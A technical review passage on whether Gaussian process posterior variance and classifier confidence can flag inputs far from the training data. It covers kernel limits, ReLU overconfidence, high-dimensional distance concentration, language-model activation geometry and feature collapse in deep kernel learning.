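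*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why the weights agree. In one dimension, if the length scale becomes very long compared with the range of the data and the prior variance grows at a suitable rate, regression with a kernel of finite smoothness tends to a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The type of spline depends only on how many derivatives the random functions have. They have one under both the ReLU NNGP kernel and the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, so the limit for both is a cubic spline. Closely spaced training points put both kernels near this limit locally, where their other differences no longer matter.

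Barthelmé and colleagues prove that two Gaussian processes have the same predictive variances if they give exactly the same fitted values for every set of training inputs and every noise level. The theorem does not apply to the NNGP and Matérn kernels because their match is approximate and depends on dense data.

The equivalence of the function spaces limits how much the variances can differ, but only loosely. If two kernels have the same function space, their norms agree up to constant factors. Their noise-free posterior variances on the sphere do too, because of the link between variance and worst-case error that Kanagawa and colleagues describe. Both variances must therefore shrink at the same rate near dense data. But the constants can be large. The two kernels in the table have equivalent function spaces on the circle, yet their variance ratios at x = 1 differ by a factor of more than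 20.

### Choosing a kernel by its predictions

The same problem arises within the Matérn family. In *Identifiability and Sensitivity Analysis of Kriging Weights for the Matérn Kernel*, Muyskens, Priest and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each parameter affects the weights and the posterior variance. They predicted at the centre of a one-dimensional grid of 20 training points and varied the length scale from 0.01 to 5. Without noise, the length scale accounted for 0.1% of the variation in the weights and the smoothness parameter for 22.4%. Most of the rest depended on which training point a weight belonged to. The length scale accounted for 10.4% of the variation in the posterior variance, and the prior variance for 25.7%.

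Multiplying the prior variance and the noise variance by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the posterior variance by that number. So a method that evaluates a model only by its predictions cannot determine the scale of the posterior variance. An alarm based on the variance ratio avoids this problem but still depends on the length scale.

The companion study recommends estimating ν and, if one parameter must be fixed, fixing the length scale. In a prediction test on telescope images of stars and galaxies, with 2,000 training images, tuning ν alone was as accurate as tuning every parameter and about 91 times as fast. This advice is risky for an alarm, because a length scale fixed in advance may be far too long.

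Comparisons on real data point the same way. Geifman and colleagues tested several kernels on 90 small classification datasets, including the ordinary Laplace kernel and a version modified to scale with the norms of the inputs:

|x| |x′| exp(−c√(1 − cos θ)).

The variance ratio stays constant along every ray from the origin under the modified kernel, as it does with a bias-free ReLU network, but not under the ordinary kernel. Average accuracy was 81.1% for the ordinary kernel, 81.7% for the modified one and 82.0% for the tangent kernel. A modeller choosing by accuracy would have had a slight reason to prefer a kernel whose variance ratio does not reflect distance along a ray. The differences are small, but their direction fits the conflict that D'Angelo and Henning describe between good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

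Good test accuracy does not show how a kernel behaves far from the data. Test inputs usually come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so they mostly test the short distances at which these kernels agree. To find out whether the variance can flag unsafe inputs, a modeller has to compute the variance ratio at inputs progressively farther from the training set, in several directions.

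## From posterior variance to a classifier's confidence

A Gaussian process classifier gives each input a score f(x), which can be any real number, and a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. The posterior variance is the variance of this score, but a deployed classifier usually reports only the probability. Many alarms respond to low confidence, meaning a low probability for the most likely class, and high variance does not guarantee low confidence. With a score variance of 4, the confidence is 0.5 if the mean score is 0, but 0.998 if the mean is 10.

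### Averaging over the score

Suppose the score f at an input has mean μ and variance v. With class labels, the posterior over f is not exactly Gaussian, so in practice μ and v are approximations. The predicted probability is the average of sigmoid(f) over this posterior. This average has no closed form, so *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses an approximation from the early 1990s.

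It relies on Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The curves sigmoid(f) and Φ(af) have the same slope at zero if a² = π/8, and they stay close elsewhere. Φ(af) is the probability that an independent standard Gaussian variable Z falls below af. Since Z − af is Gaussian with mean −aμ and variance 1 + a²v, the average of Φ(af) is exactly Φ(aμ/√(1 + a²v)). Changing Φ back into a sigmoid gives

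**probability ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).**

The variance moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same. When μ and √v are both large, the exact average approaches Φ(μ/√v), and the approximation is wrong by less than 0.02. Far from the data, the classifier's confidence therefore depends on how the mean grows compared with the standard deviation.

With more than two classes, a softmax replaces the sigmoid and divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials. One simple approximation averages each exponential separately, which gives exp(μ + v/2), and then divides by the sum of these averages. If every class has the same variance, it cancels out and doesn't affect the confidence.

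Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid this by replacing the exponentials with sigmoids. They apply the formula above to each class and then divide by the total. As the variances grow relative to the means, the probabilities become equal, as they should. On image datasets including ImageNet, this method gave better uncertainty estimates than averaging softmax outputs over random samples, without the computation that sampling requires.

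### Full confidence along almost every ray

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, so v = 0 and the confidence depends only on the mean score. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for a ReLU classifier this confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin.

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is affine within each. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns, and the ray eventually stays in a single region. There, every class's score changes linearly with distance along the ray. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class tends to 1. Temperature scaling, a common correction that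 divides all the scores by a constant, only delays this.

Hein and colleagues tested how far out the problem begins by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not cover real images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when they forced the enlarged images back into the valid range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence. Training the networks to be uncertain on noise raised the median factor to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 kinds of object.

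The theorem does not cover smooth activations such as GELU, which many current models use. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly in one direction and flattens in the other. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a patient's disease class from a brain scan and a future date. On synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed dates.

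### A Bayesian cap on confidence

Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a two-class ReLU network keeps the confidence below 1. It is enough to treat only the last layer this way. Let φ be the vector of features that enters this layer, and let its weights have mean m and covariance Σ. The mean score is m·φ, which is at most |m||φ|. The variance is φᵀΣφ, which is at least λmin|φ|², where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The feature length cancels, so

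confidence ≤ sigmoid(|m| / √(πλmin/8)).

The cap can be too high to be useful. With |m| = 5 and λmin = 0.01, it equals 1 to more than 30 decimal places.

The table shows a network whose mean score is 2c when some input is multiplied by c. The variance is zero in the first case and grows as c² or c³ in the others.

| Scale c | Confidence, no variance | Confidence, variance c² | Confidence, variance c³ |
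|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

When the variance grows quadratically, the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate, so the confidence settles near 0.96 however far the input moves. The exact average settles near 0.98. The classifier is also more confident at c = 1,000 than at c = 1, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would treat the distant input as the more familiar one.

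The ReLU NNGP kernel has the same problem because its prior variance grows quadratically. In the earlier example with one training point and no biases, the posterior variance at the training point was 0.09. If the mean score there is 1, confidence rises from 0.73 at that point to 0.995 far out along the same ray.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the idea with a Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its covariance from the curvature of the training loss. On noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100, a network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes was 98.9% confident on average. A last-layer Laplace approximation reduced this to 50.6%, and the AUROC for detecting the noise rose from 0.11 to nearly 1. However, confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96% to 76%. The researchers chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain it made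 the model on random noise, which favours the method in this test.

The results were less consistent when there were ten classes and the noise was multiplied by 2,000. Last-layer Laplace reduced confidence to 17% on CIFAR-10, but confidence remained at 99.9% on MNIST, with an AUROC of only 0.10. A Laplace approximation over all layers reduced confidence on MNIST to 56% and raised the AUROC to 0.97.

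*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration but don't resolve it. It proposes a Gaussian over the network's weights, with unit variance in directions that leave the predictions on the training data unchanged and zero variance in the others. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and OOD detection for large models. But if a ReLU network's scores are approximated as linear in the weights, their variance under any Gaussian over finitely many weights grows at most quadratically with distance from the training data, so this choice does not by itself bring confidence back to 0.5.

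### Adding infinitely many ReLU features

To make the variance grow faster, the number of active units must keep increasing with distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, place ReLU units evenly along each input axis, with kinks at every position t and independent random weights. At a positive input x, the units with kinks between 0 and x are active, and each contributes (x − t)² to the variance. In the limit of infinitely many units, the total is

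σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − t)² dt = σ²x³/3.

A mirror-image set of units covers negative inputs, and the kernel averages over the input dimensions. The even spacing of the kinks is essential. The ReLU NNGP kernel also comes from infinitely many units, but most of their kinks lie near the origin.

The method adds this Gaussian process to the score of a trained Bayesian network. The process has zero mean, so it does not change the mean score. If the training data are centred and scaled to lie close to the origin, the added variance is negligible there, so the process does not need to be conditioned on the data. Far from the data, the score's standard deviation grows as c^(3/2) while its mean grows as c. With K classes, the confidence therefore tends to 1/K, as the paper proves under the linear and sigmoid approximations.

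Because the method never conditions the added process on the data, the extra variance measures distance from the origin rather than from the training points. If the data form a ring around the origin, the extra variance is lowest in the empty centre. The method also adds the same kernel at the network's hidden layers, which may separate some inputs that are close together in the original space.

In one test on noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension lowered the confidence of an all-layer Laplace approximation from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number pictures. The ideal for ten classes is 10%, but the small number of samples can explain the whole remaining gap. The researchers averaged only ten random samples, and when the variance is very large, each sample puts almost all its probability on one random class. With ten samples spread at random over ten classes, the most frequent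 class gets 27.5% of them on average.

Closer to the data, the benefit was uneven. The researchers measured the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets. When they tuned the added variance only for good predictions on validation data, the rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST but barely changed for CIFAR-10, from 29.8% to 29.6%. When they also tuned it for uncertainty on synthetic noise images, the CIFAR-10 rate fell to 24.2%.

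This second kind of tuning made the confidence less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, rose from 2.8% to 12.5%. A single variance setting per layer cannot easily give outliers high variance and nearby training data low variance.

### Confidence under a Matérn prior

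With a Matérn kernel and a zero-mean prior, the posterior mean score returns to zero far from the training data, because it is a weighted sum of kernel values that all vanish there. With two classes, the confidence then returns to 0.5 whatever the prior variance, even if the variance does not grow with distance.

For example, take a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and a prior variance of 4, and suppose the score at one training point is known to be 4. The confidence is 0.98 at the training point, 0.79 one length scale away, 0.59 at two and 0.52 at three. Most of this drop comes from the mean, since ignoring the variance would still give a confidence of only 0.53 at three length scales.

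Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for networks of radial-basis units centred on the training points. The networks' scores have the same form as the posterior mean under a squared exponential kernel, and the class probabilities become equal far from the data.

A nonzero prior mean removes this protection. If 95% of the training labels belong to one class, a modeller might set the prior mean score to 2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. With a prior variance of 1, the classifier would be 92% confident of that class arbitrarily far from the data, even though the variance ratio there is 1. An alarm on low confidence might therefore miss an input that an alarm on the variance ratio would flag.

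Another approach is to report how densely the training data cover an input's features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, uses such a density as its measure of evidence. Under mild conditions on a ReLU encoder, this evidence tends to zero along almost every ray.

### NNGP classifiers on images

Most unfamiliar images in practice lie within the normal pixel range, where limits along a ray are of little use. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, ran an early large-scale test of NNGP classifiers on such images. They applied a softmax to the NNGP's scores and sampled from the posterior, using CIFAR-10 as training data. For comparison, they trained finite networks with the same architecture and shared settings. The table gives their results for convolutional networks,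 which apply the same small filters across an image.

| Test images | Measure | Finite network | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 with the heaviest artificial fog | Accuracy | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with the heaviest artificial fog | ECE | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Mean confidence | 0.718 | 0.463 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean confidence | 0.812 | 0.474 |

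Retuning every setting of the finite network raised its accuracy to 63.2% but left its ECE at 0.265. Adlam and colleagues concluded that poor calibration is partly due to ordinary training, more than to the prior implied by the random initial weights.

The lower confidence on house numbers is weaker evidence for OOD detection than it looks. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so the NNGP's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 was between 0.58 and 0.64, and it fell by 0.12 to 0.18 on the house numbers. By the same reasoning, the finite network's confidence fell by at most 0.14. The NNGP was less confident on both datasets, but these averages do not show that it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones much better than the finite network did.

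Exact NNGP inference is slow and less accurate than the best networks, so the researchers also placed an NNGP on the features of EfficientNet-B3, an image network already trained on ImageNet. They fitted it to CIFAR-10, treating the class labels as regression targets, and tested it on many kinds and strengths of image corruption. Its median ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.160 for an ordinary small network on the same features and 0.028 for an ensemble that also used dropout and temperature scaling. The NNGP and the ensemble both had a median accuracy of 81.3%.

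Retraining all of EfficientNet's weights, without any Gaussian process, worked better still, with a median accuracy of 89.4% and an ECE of 0.015. Adding an NNGP to the retrained features raised the ECE to 0.022. With the original features, a squared exponential kernel performed about as well as the NNGP kernel, so the good calibration did not depend on a kernel derived from a neural network.

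## What distance means in high-dimensional representations

Under a Matérn or squared exponential kernel, the posterior variance approaches the prior variance as an input moves away from the training data. In one or two dimensions, distant inputs are easy to spot. But the features inside a large network can have thousands of dimensions, and there even an ordinary new input is far from every training example.

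### Distances concentrate

Suppose a network computes 4,096 features for each input, and on familiar inputs the features are independent standard normal variables. The difference between two familiar inputs in any one feature then has variance 2. The squared distance between them is the sum of 4,096 squared differences, so it has a mean of 8,192 and a standard deviation of 181. The distance itself is therefore about 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.

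With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 10, the correlation at that distance is about 10⁻¹⁸. Every new input then has a variance ratio of 1, whether or not it resembles the training data, so an alarm based on variance would flag all of them.

A length scale of 90.5 raises the correlation between ordinary inputs to 0.607. At this length scale, increasing one feature of a familiar input by ten standard deviations adds about 100 to its squared distance from each training input, but lowers the correlation only to 0.603.

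The variance barely changes either. If all pairs of inputs have a correlation of 0.607, the function behaves like an unknown constant with variance 0.607 plus an independent part with variance 0.393 at each input. A modest training set is enough to estimate the constant but little else. With 100 noise-free training points, the variance ratio is about 0.39 for an ordinary new input and 0.40 for the shifted one. The unrounded difference is 0.007, which is about the standard deviation of the ratio among ordinary inputs, so the AUROC is only about 0.78. Yet checking the features one by one would expose the shift immediately, because only about one ordinary input in 430 has any feature more than five standard deviations from zero.

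Euclidean distance responds much more to small changes in many features. Shifting every feature by one standard deviation lowers the correlation from 0.607 to 0.47.

A common measure of the problem is relative contrast, which is the difference between the distances to the farthest and nearest neighbours, divided by the distance to the nearest. With 10,000 training points in this example, the nearest is about 87 away and the farthest about 94, so the contrast is about 8%. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that when the contrast falls close to zero, systems that look up the stored texts nearest to a query become very sensitive to noise.

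Distance can still be useful when contrast is low. In simulations in *The Curse Revisited* (2021), the contrast tended to zero, but a noisy point's nearest neighbour was still the correct one if the real differences between points grew fast enough with dimension. How well distance reveals a shift depends on the shift's size relative to the random spread in distances. In the example, that spread is about 1 for any number of features. To lie three units farther away than usual, an input must shift by about 23 standard deviations in one feature or 0.37 in every feature.

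### Intrinsic dimension, whitening and separate length scales

Real features are rarely independent. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that distances concentrate more slowly when dimensions depend on one another. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many high-dimensional datasets have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few directions account for most of the variation.

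For Gaussian features, the effect has a simple formula. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal direction. The standard deviation of the squared distance, divided by its mean, is

√(2/D), with D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

D acts as an effective number of dimensions. If all 4,096 directions have equal variance, D is 4,096 and the squared distance varies by 2%. If 20 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,076 have variance 0.001, D is 29 and the squared distance varies by 26%.

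With the length scale again equal to the typical distance, a ten-standard-deviation shift along one of the 20 main directions now lowers the correlation from 0.607 to 0.215. A ten-standard-deviation shift along a minor direction lowers it only to 0.606. Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps when unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in directions where those data already vary, but not when they differ in directions where the data are almost constant.

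Whitening rescales the features so that every direction has unit variance and no two are correlated. A shift along a minor direction then counts as much as a shift along any other, but D returns to 4,096 and the correlation falls only to 0.603 for either kind of shift. Whitening assumes that the minor directions carry useful information and not just noise. It also needs a lot of data, because the covariance matrix of 1,000 examples has rank at most 999 and cannot be used to estimate the scale of the remaining 3,097 directions.

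Automatic relevance determination uses the labels to fit a separate length scale for each feature, which determines how much that feature affects the correlation. Suppose all 4,096 features are standard normal again, and the fit gives 20 of them a length scale of 6.3 and the rest extremely long ones. A ten-standard-deviation shift in one of the 20 lowers the correlation from 0.607 to 0.174, while a shift in any other feature has almost no effect. Using this method to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that they differ in features that matter for the labels, and that there are enough labels to identify those features.

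### Length scales in Bayesian optimisation

Most of the recent work on length scales in high dimensions comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum of a function using few evaluations. It fits a Gaussian process to the evaluations so far and uses the posterior mean and variance to choose the next input. For many years, researchers believed the method worked only up to about 20 dimensions.

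Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, blamed the usual assumptions about length scales. They spread points evenly over the unit cube and used a squared exponential kernel with a fixed length scale of 0.5. In 24 dimensions, even 5,000 points were practically independent under the model. Since typical distances grow as √D, where D is now the number of input dimensions, they proposed a prior on the length scale that grows at the same rate:

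ln ℓ ~ N(μ₀ + ½ ln D, σ₀²), with μ₀ = √2 and σ₀ = √3.

With this change, a standard method matched or beat specialised ones on most of their high-dimensional problems, the largest of which had 6,392 dimensions.

This prior does little to determine how an alarm would behave. At the most likely length scale, two random points in the cube have a correlation of about 0.14. At the median length scale, which is 20 times as long, even opposite corners have a correlation of 0.97. One noise-free label would then reduce the variance ratio to less than 0.06 everywhere in the cube, so no alarm with a reasonable threshold could go off.

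The data may do little to determine the length scales. On a 388-dimensional task with three especially important inputs, the length scales that Hvarfner and colleagues fitted to 250 evaluations did not consistently distinguish those three from the rest. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that the fit can fail to start if the initial length scale is short, because all correlations are then close to zero and the gradient of the marginal likelihood vanishes. In a test with 1,000 dimensions and ten observations, the length scale stayed at its starting value of 0.69, a software default that an operator could easily mistake for an estimate.

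*GPRidge* (2026), which presents a method for finding the paths that chemical reactions follow, describes the errors caused by a poorly chosen length scale. If the length scale is too short, the variance stays at its prior value, so near-duplicates of known molecular geometries look informative. If it is too long, the variance is very small even where the predicted forces are wrong.

A simpler approach is to set the length scale in proportion to the typical distance between training inputs. *Scalable Derivative Gaussian Processes via Exact Gradient Reduction* (2026) uses a length scale of 0.69 times the median distance, which gives a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 a correlation of 0.3 at that distance. This avoids both extremes. But if nearly all distances are close to the median, familiar inputs keep a variance ratio of about 0.7 until there are enough data to reveal more than a shared constant.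 The alarm threshold then has to fall in the narrow range between 0.7 and 1.

Good optimisation results don't show that the variance measures unfamiliarity. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute good results at around 1,000 dimensions to searching near the best known input rather than to an accurate model of the whole function. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) matched the best methods with a linear kernel after mapping the inputs to a sphere. In *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of six problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, the standard method with the √D prior did at least as well as the kernels of infinitely wide networks. None of these comparisons tested whether the variance could identify unfamiliar inputs.

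### Features on a sphere

Many systems rescale each feature vector to unit length, so that only its direction matters. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses angles to look for harmful prompts in a language model's activations, because the length of the activation vector grows from layer to layer and because Euclidean distance mixes up what a concept is with how strongly it is present.

On a unit sphere no two inputs can be more than 2 apart. The limit in the definition of reversion is therefore out of reach. With a squared exponential kernel, the correlation between inputs at angle θ is

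exp(−(1 − cos θ)/ℓ²),

which never falls below exp(−2/ℓ²). For one noise-free training point, the highest possible variance ratio is 0.98 with a length scale of 1, 0.63 with 2 and 0.15 with 5. A short length scale can still keep the ratio close to 1 over most of the sphere, but the modeller has to choose it, and a proof about distant inputs does not help.

The usable range of distances is often even smaller. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so unrelated inputs lie about 1.41 apart. If the training data contain two opposite vectors, no input can be farther than 1.41 from both.

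Doumont and Fan's mapping to the sphere adds one dimension and sends every input to a different point, so it keeps information about length. But as inputs move outwards, their points on the sphere all approach the same pole. The variance therefore tends to the same limit in every direction.

### The geometry of language-model activations

Unlike the features in the first example, language model activations are not close to independent. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often anisotropic, meaning that they lie in a narrow cone and even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors). Researchers first saw this as a defect, but Bernas and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect a low intrinsic dimension that helps models generalise.

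A few coordinates can dominate the measured similarity or distance between representations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four older models whose representations have 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, and a single coordinate contributed 76% of it. In the last layer of XLNet, similarities recalculated without the most dominant coordinate explained only 3% of the variation in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. However, removing the dominant coordinates had little effect on either model's predictions.

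A large coordinate with the same value in every vector raises cosine similarity but cancels out of Euclidean distance, which depends only on differences. A large coordinate distorts Euclidean distance only if it varies, but even a small relative variation can be enough. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found two coordinates in LLaMA2-7B that become very large at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, these coordinates averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. The median activation in the same layer has a magnitude of about 0.2.

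Suppose each of the model's other 4,094 features has a standard deviation of 0.5 at these tokens, in line with the values Sun and colleagues report elsewhere. The two massive coordinates then account for 96% of the expected squared distance. Their variation is not needed for accuracy on standard tasks, which stayed at 68.9% when Sun and colleagues fixed the massive activations at their average values. Setting the activations to zero cut accuracy to 36.8%.

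The effect of massive values on an alarm depends on which tokens' activations it uses. If it uses only the last token of a prompt, its input may never include a massive value. If it averages over all tokens, a single value of 2,557 adds 51 to the average for a 50-token prompt and 26 for a 100-token prompt, so the alarm would largely measure prompt length.

Activations also differ between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while in other models it took hundreds of directions to account for as much. An operator therefore cannot reuse a length scale across models, or even across two sets of features from the same model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares two ways of summarising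 a sentence with Mamba, a language model that updates an internal state as it reads. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, against 0.453 for averages over the tokens. If the final states are rescaled to unit length and the length scale is 1, one noise-free label on a sentence about cats leaves a variance ratio of about 0.0002 for a sentence about quantum mechanics.

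Timkey and van Schijndel prevent a few coordinates from dominating by standardising each feature (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). This made similarities between words agree better with human judgements in nearly all layers. Unlike rescaling to unit length, standardising puts no upper limit on distance. But it gives a meaningless feature the same weight as an informative one, and with thousands of features the distances can concentrate again.

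### A test on raw pixels

D'Angelo and Henning tested how well different kernels detect unfamiliar images when distance is measured between raw pixels. They divided the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1. For each pair, they trained a Gaussian process on 1,000 images of 784 pixels each to tell the two digits apart. As in their two-dimensional tests, they treated the task as regression and scored each image by the standard deviation of f.

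The unfamiliar images showed either the eight digits not in the pair or clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The table shows averages over the five pairs. For the cosine networks, it gives the length scale of the squared exponential part of the kernel.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, unseen digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine network, ℓ = 2.8 | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
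| Squared exponential, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Cosine network, ℓ = 8.9 | 99.5% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network, ℓ = 28 | 98.9% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU network | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error-function network | 98.8% | 0.884 | 0.996 |

The ReLU and error-function kernels did slightly better on clothing than the squared exponential kernel, even though theory favors the squared exponential because its variance, unlike theirs, reverts to the prior. On unseen digits, all the kernels scored between about 0.85 and 0.90, and most differences between them were much smaller than the variation between digit pairs (standard deviation about 0.06).

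Among the kernels with a length scale, the AUROC on clothing rises steadily as the length scale grows, plausibly because clothing fills parts of the frame that are dark in almost every digit. A kernel with a long length scale behaves almost like a linear one, and its variance stays relatively high in directions that the training images barely cover. The ReLU kernel may benefit from the same effect. If so, its success is weak evidence of how it behaves far from the training data.

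Unseen digits use the same parts of the frame as familiar ones, so they are harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning found that some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some ordinary test images were. The squared exponential kernel gave high variance to some ordinary digits when its length scale was short and low variance to some unfamiliar images when it was long, and no value in between avoided both errors. In the two-dimensional slices of pixel space that they plotted, the ReLU kernel gave the lowest variance to points that hardly looked like digits.

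D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a measure of similarity suited to images might overcome the problems of the squared exponential kernel. One option is to measure distances between the features a trained network extracts from the images, provided training has not mapped clearly different images to nearly the same features.

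## Gaussian processes on learned features as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Distances between raw images or texts are a poor measure of their similarity, so most detectors apply the Gaussian process to the features of a trained network. The network h maps an input x to a feature vector h(x), and the Gaussian process uses the kernel k(h(x), h(x′)). With a stationary kernel, the Gaussian process's posterior variance reflects how far h(x) lies from the training features. Deep kernel learning trains the network and the Gaussian process together. Another option is to train the network first, then fit the Gaussian process to its features while keeping the network's weights fixed.

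A Gaussian process doesn't need a network to extract features when its inputs are a few well-chosen measurements. Kasparian, Jeske and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics*, predicted the polarisation of a target in a particle accelerator from microwave frequency, beam current and accumulated radiation dose. They report that Gaussian processes on these three inputs reliably identified regions outside the training data, while an ordinary neural network responded only weakly to them. Images and prompts have no such short list of measurements, so a detector for them depends on which information the network's features keep.

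### Feature collapse

The Gaussian process receives only the network's features h(x). If an unfamiliar input has exactly the same features as a familiar one, the two inputs have the same covariance with every training point, so their posterior means and variances are identical for any kernel or length scale. More training data cannot separate them, because each new example changes both variances by the same amount.

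van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, study this problem, known as feature collapse. In a two-dimensional illustration, they trained a network to separate two clusters of points and then passed a grid of other points through it. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

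Training can lead a classifier to discard differences between inputs that do not help it predict the label. For example, a network that sorts tomatoes by ripeness can rely on colour alone, and may then compute the same features for a red car as for a ripe tomato. Measuring its accuracy on other tomatoes would not reveal this problem.

Partial collapse can be almost as harmful. Suppose an input lies five units from a noise-free training point, but the network maps the two only 0.2 units apart. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, the ratio of posterior to prior variance is 0.04 when the kernel uses the features and almost exactly 1 when it uses the original inputs.

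### How training can encourage collapse

In deep kernel learning, the network's weights are hyperparameters of the kernel, and training usually maximises the marginal likelihood or an approximation to it. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) showed that this can overfit badly. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 training points, the fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. The same network trained without a Gaussian process overfitted less. The deep kernel gave nearly every pair of inputs a correlation close to 1.

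They trace this to the two parts of the marginal likelihood. Once training has found the best prior variance, the data-fit term equals −n/2 for every kernel, so kernels differ only in their complexity penalty, which is lower when correlations are high. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best prior variance depends on the labels and the kernel, which reintroduces a data-fit term. They argue that otherwise even an ordinary squared exponential kernel would always end up with an enormous length scale.

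A small example supports both sides. Let C be the matrix of prior correlations between the training inputs and r the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. With the best prior variance substituted, maximising the marginal likelihood means minimising

(n/2) log[yᵀ(C + rI)⁻¹y / n] + ½ log |C + rI|.

Suppose 50 training inputs have the label 1, 50 have the label −1, and r is 0.1. The table compares three arrangements of the features, with the labels as regression targets. Lower totals are better.

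| Arrangement of the training features | Label term | Complexity term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs uncorrelated | −4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| All inputs at one point | 115.1 | −111.7 | 3.5 |
| Each class at its own point, the two points uncorrelated | −195.7 | −108.9 | −304.6 |

As Wilson and colleagues say, the labels prevent the kernel from correlating all inputs. But a network flexible enough to map each class to its own point lowers both terms of the objective. This mapping works for the training inputs, but the objective doesn't control where the network maps unfamiliar ones.

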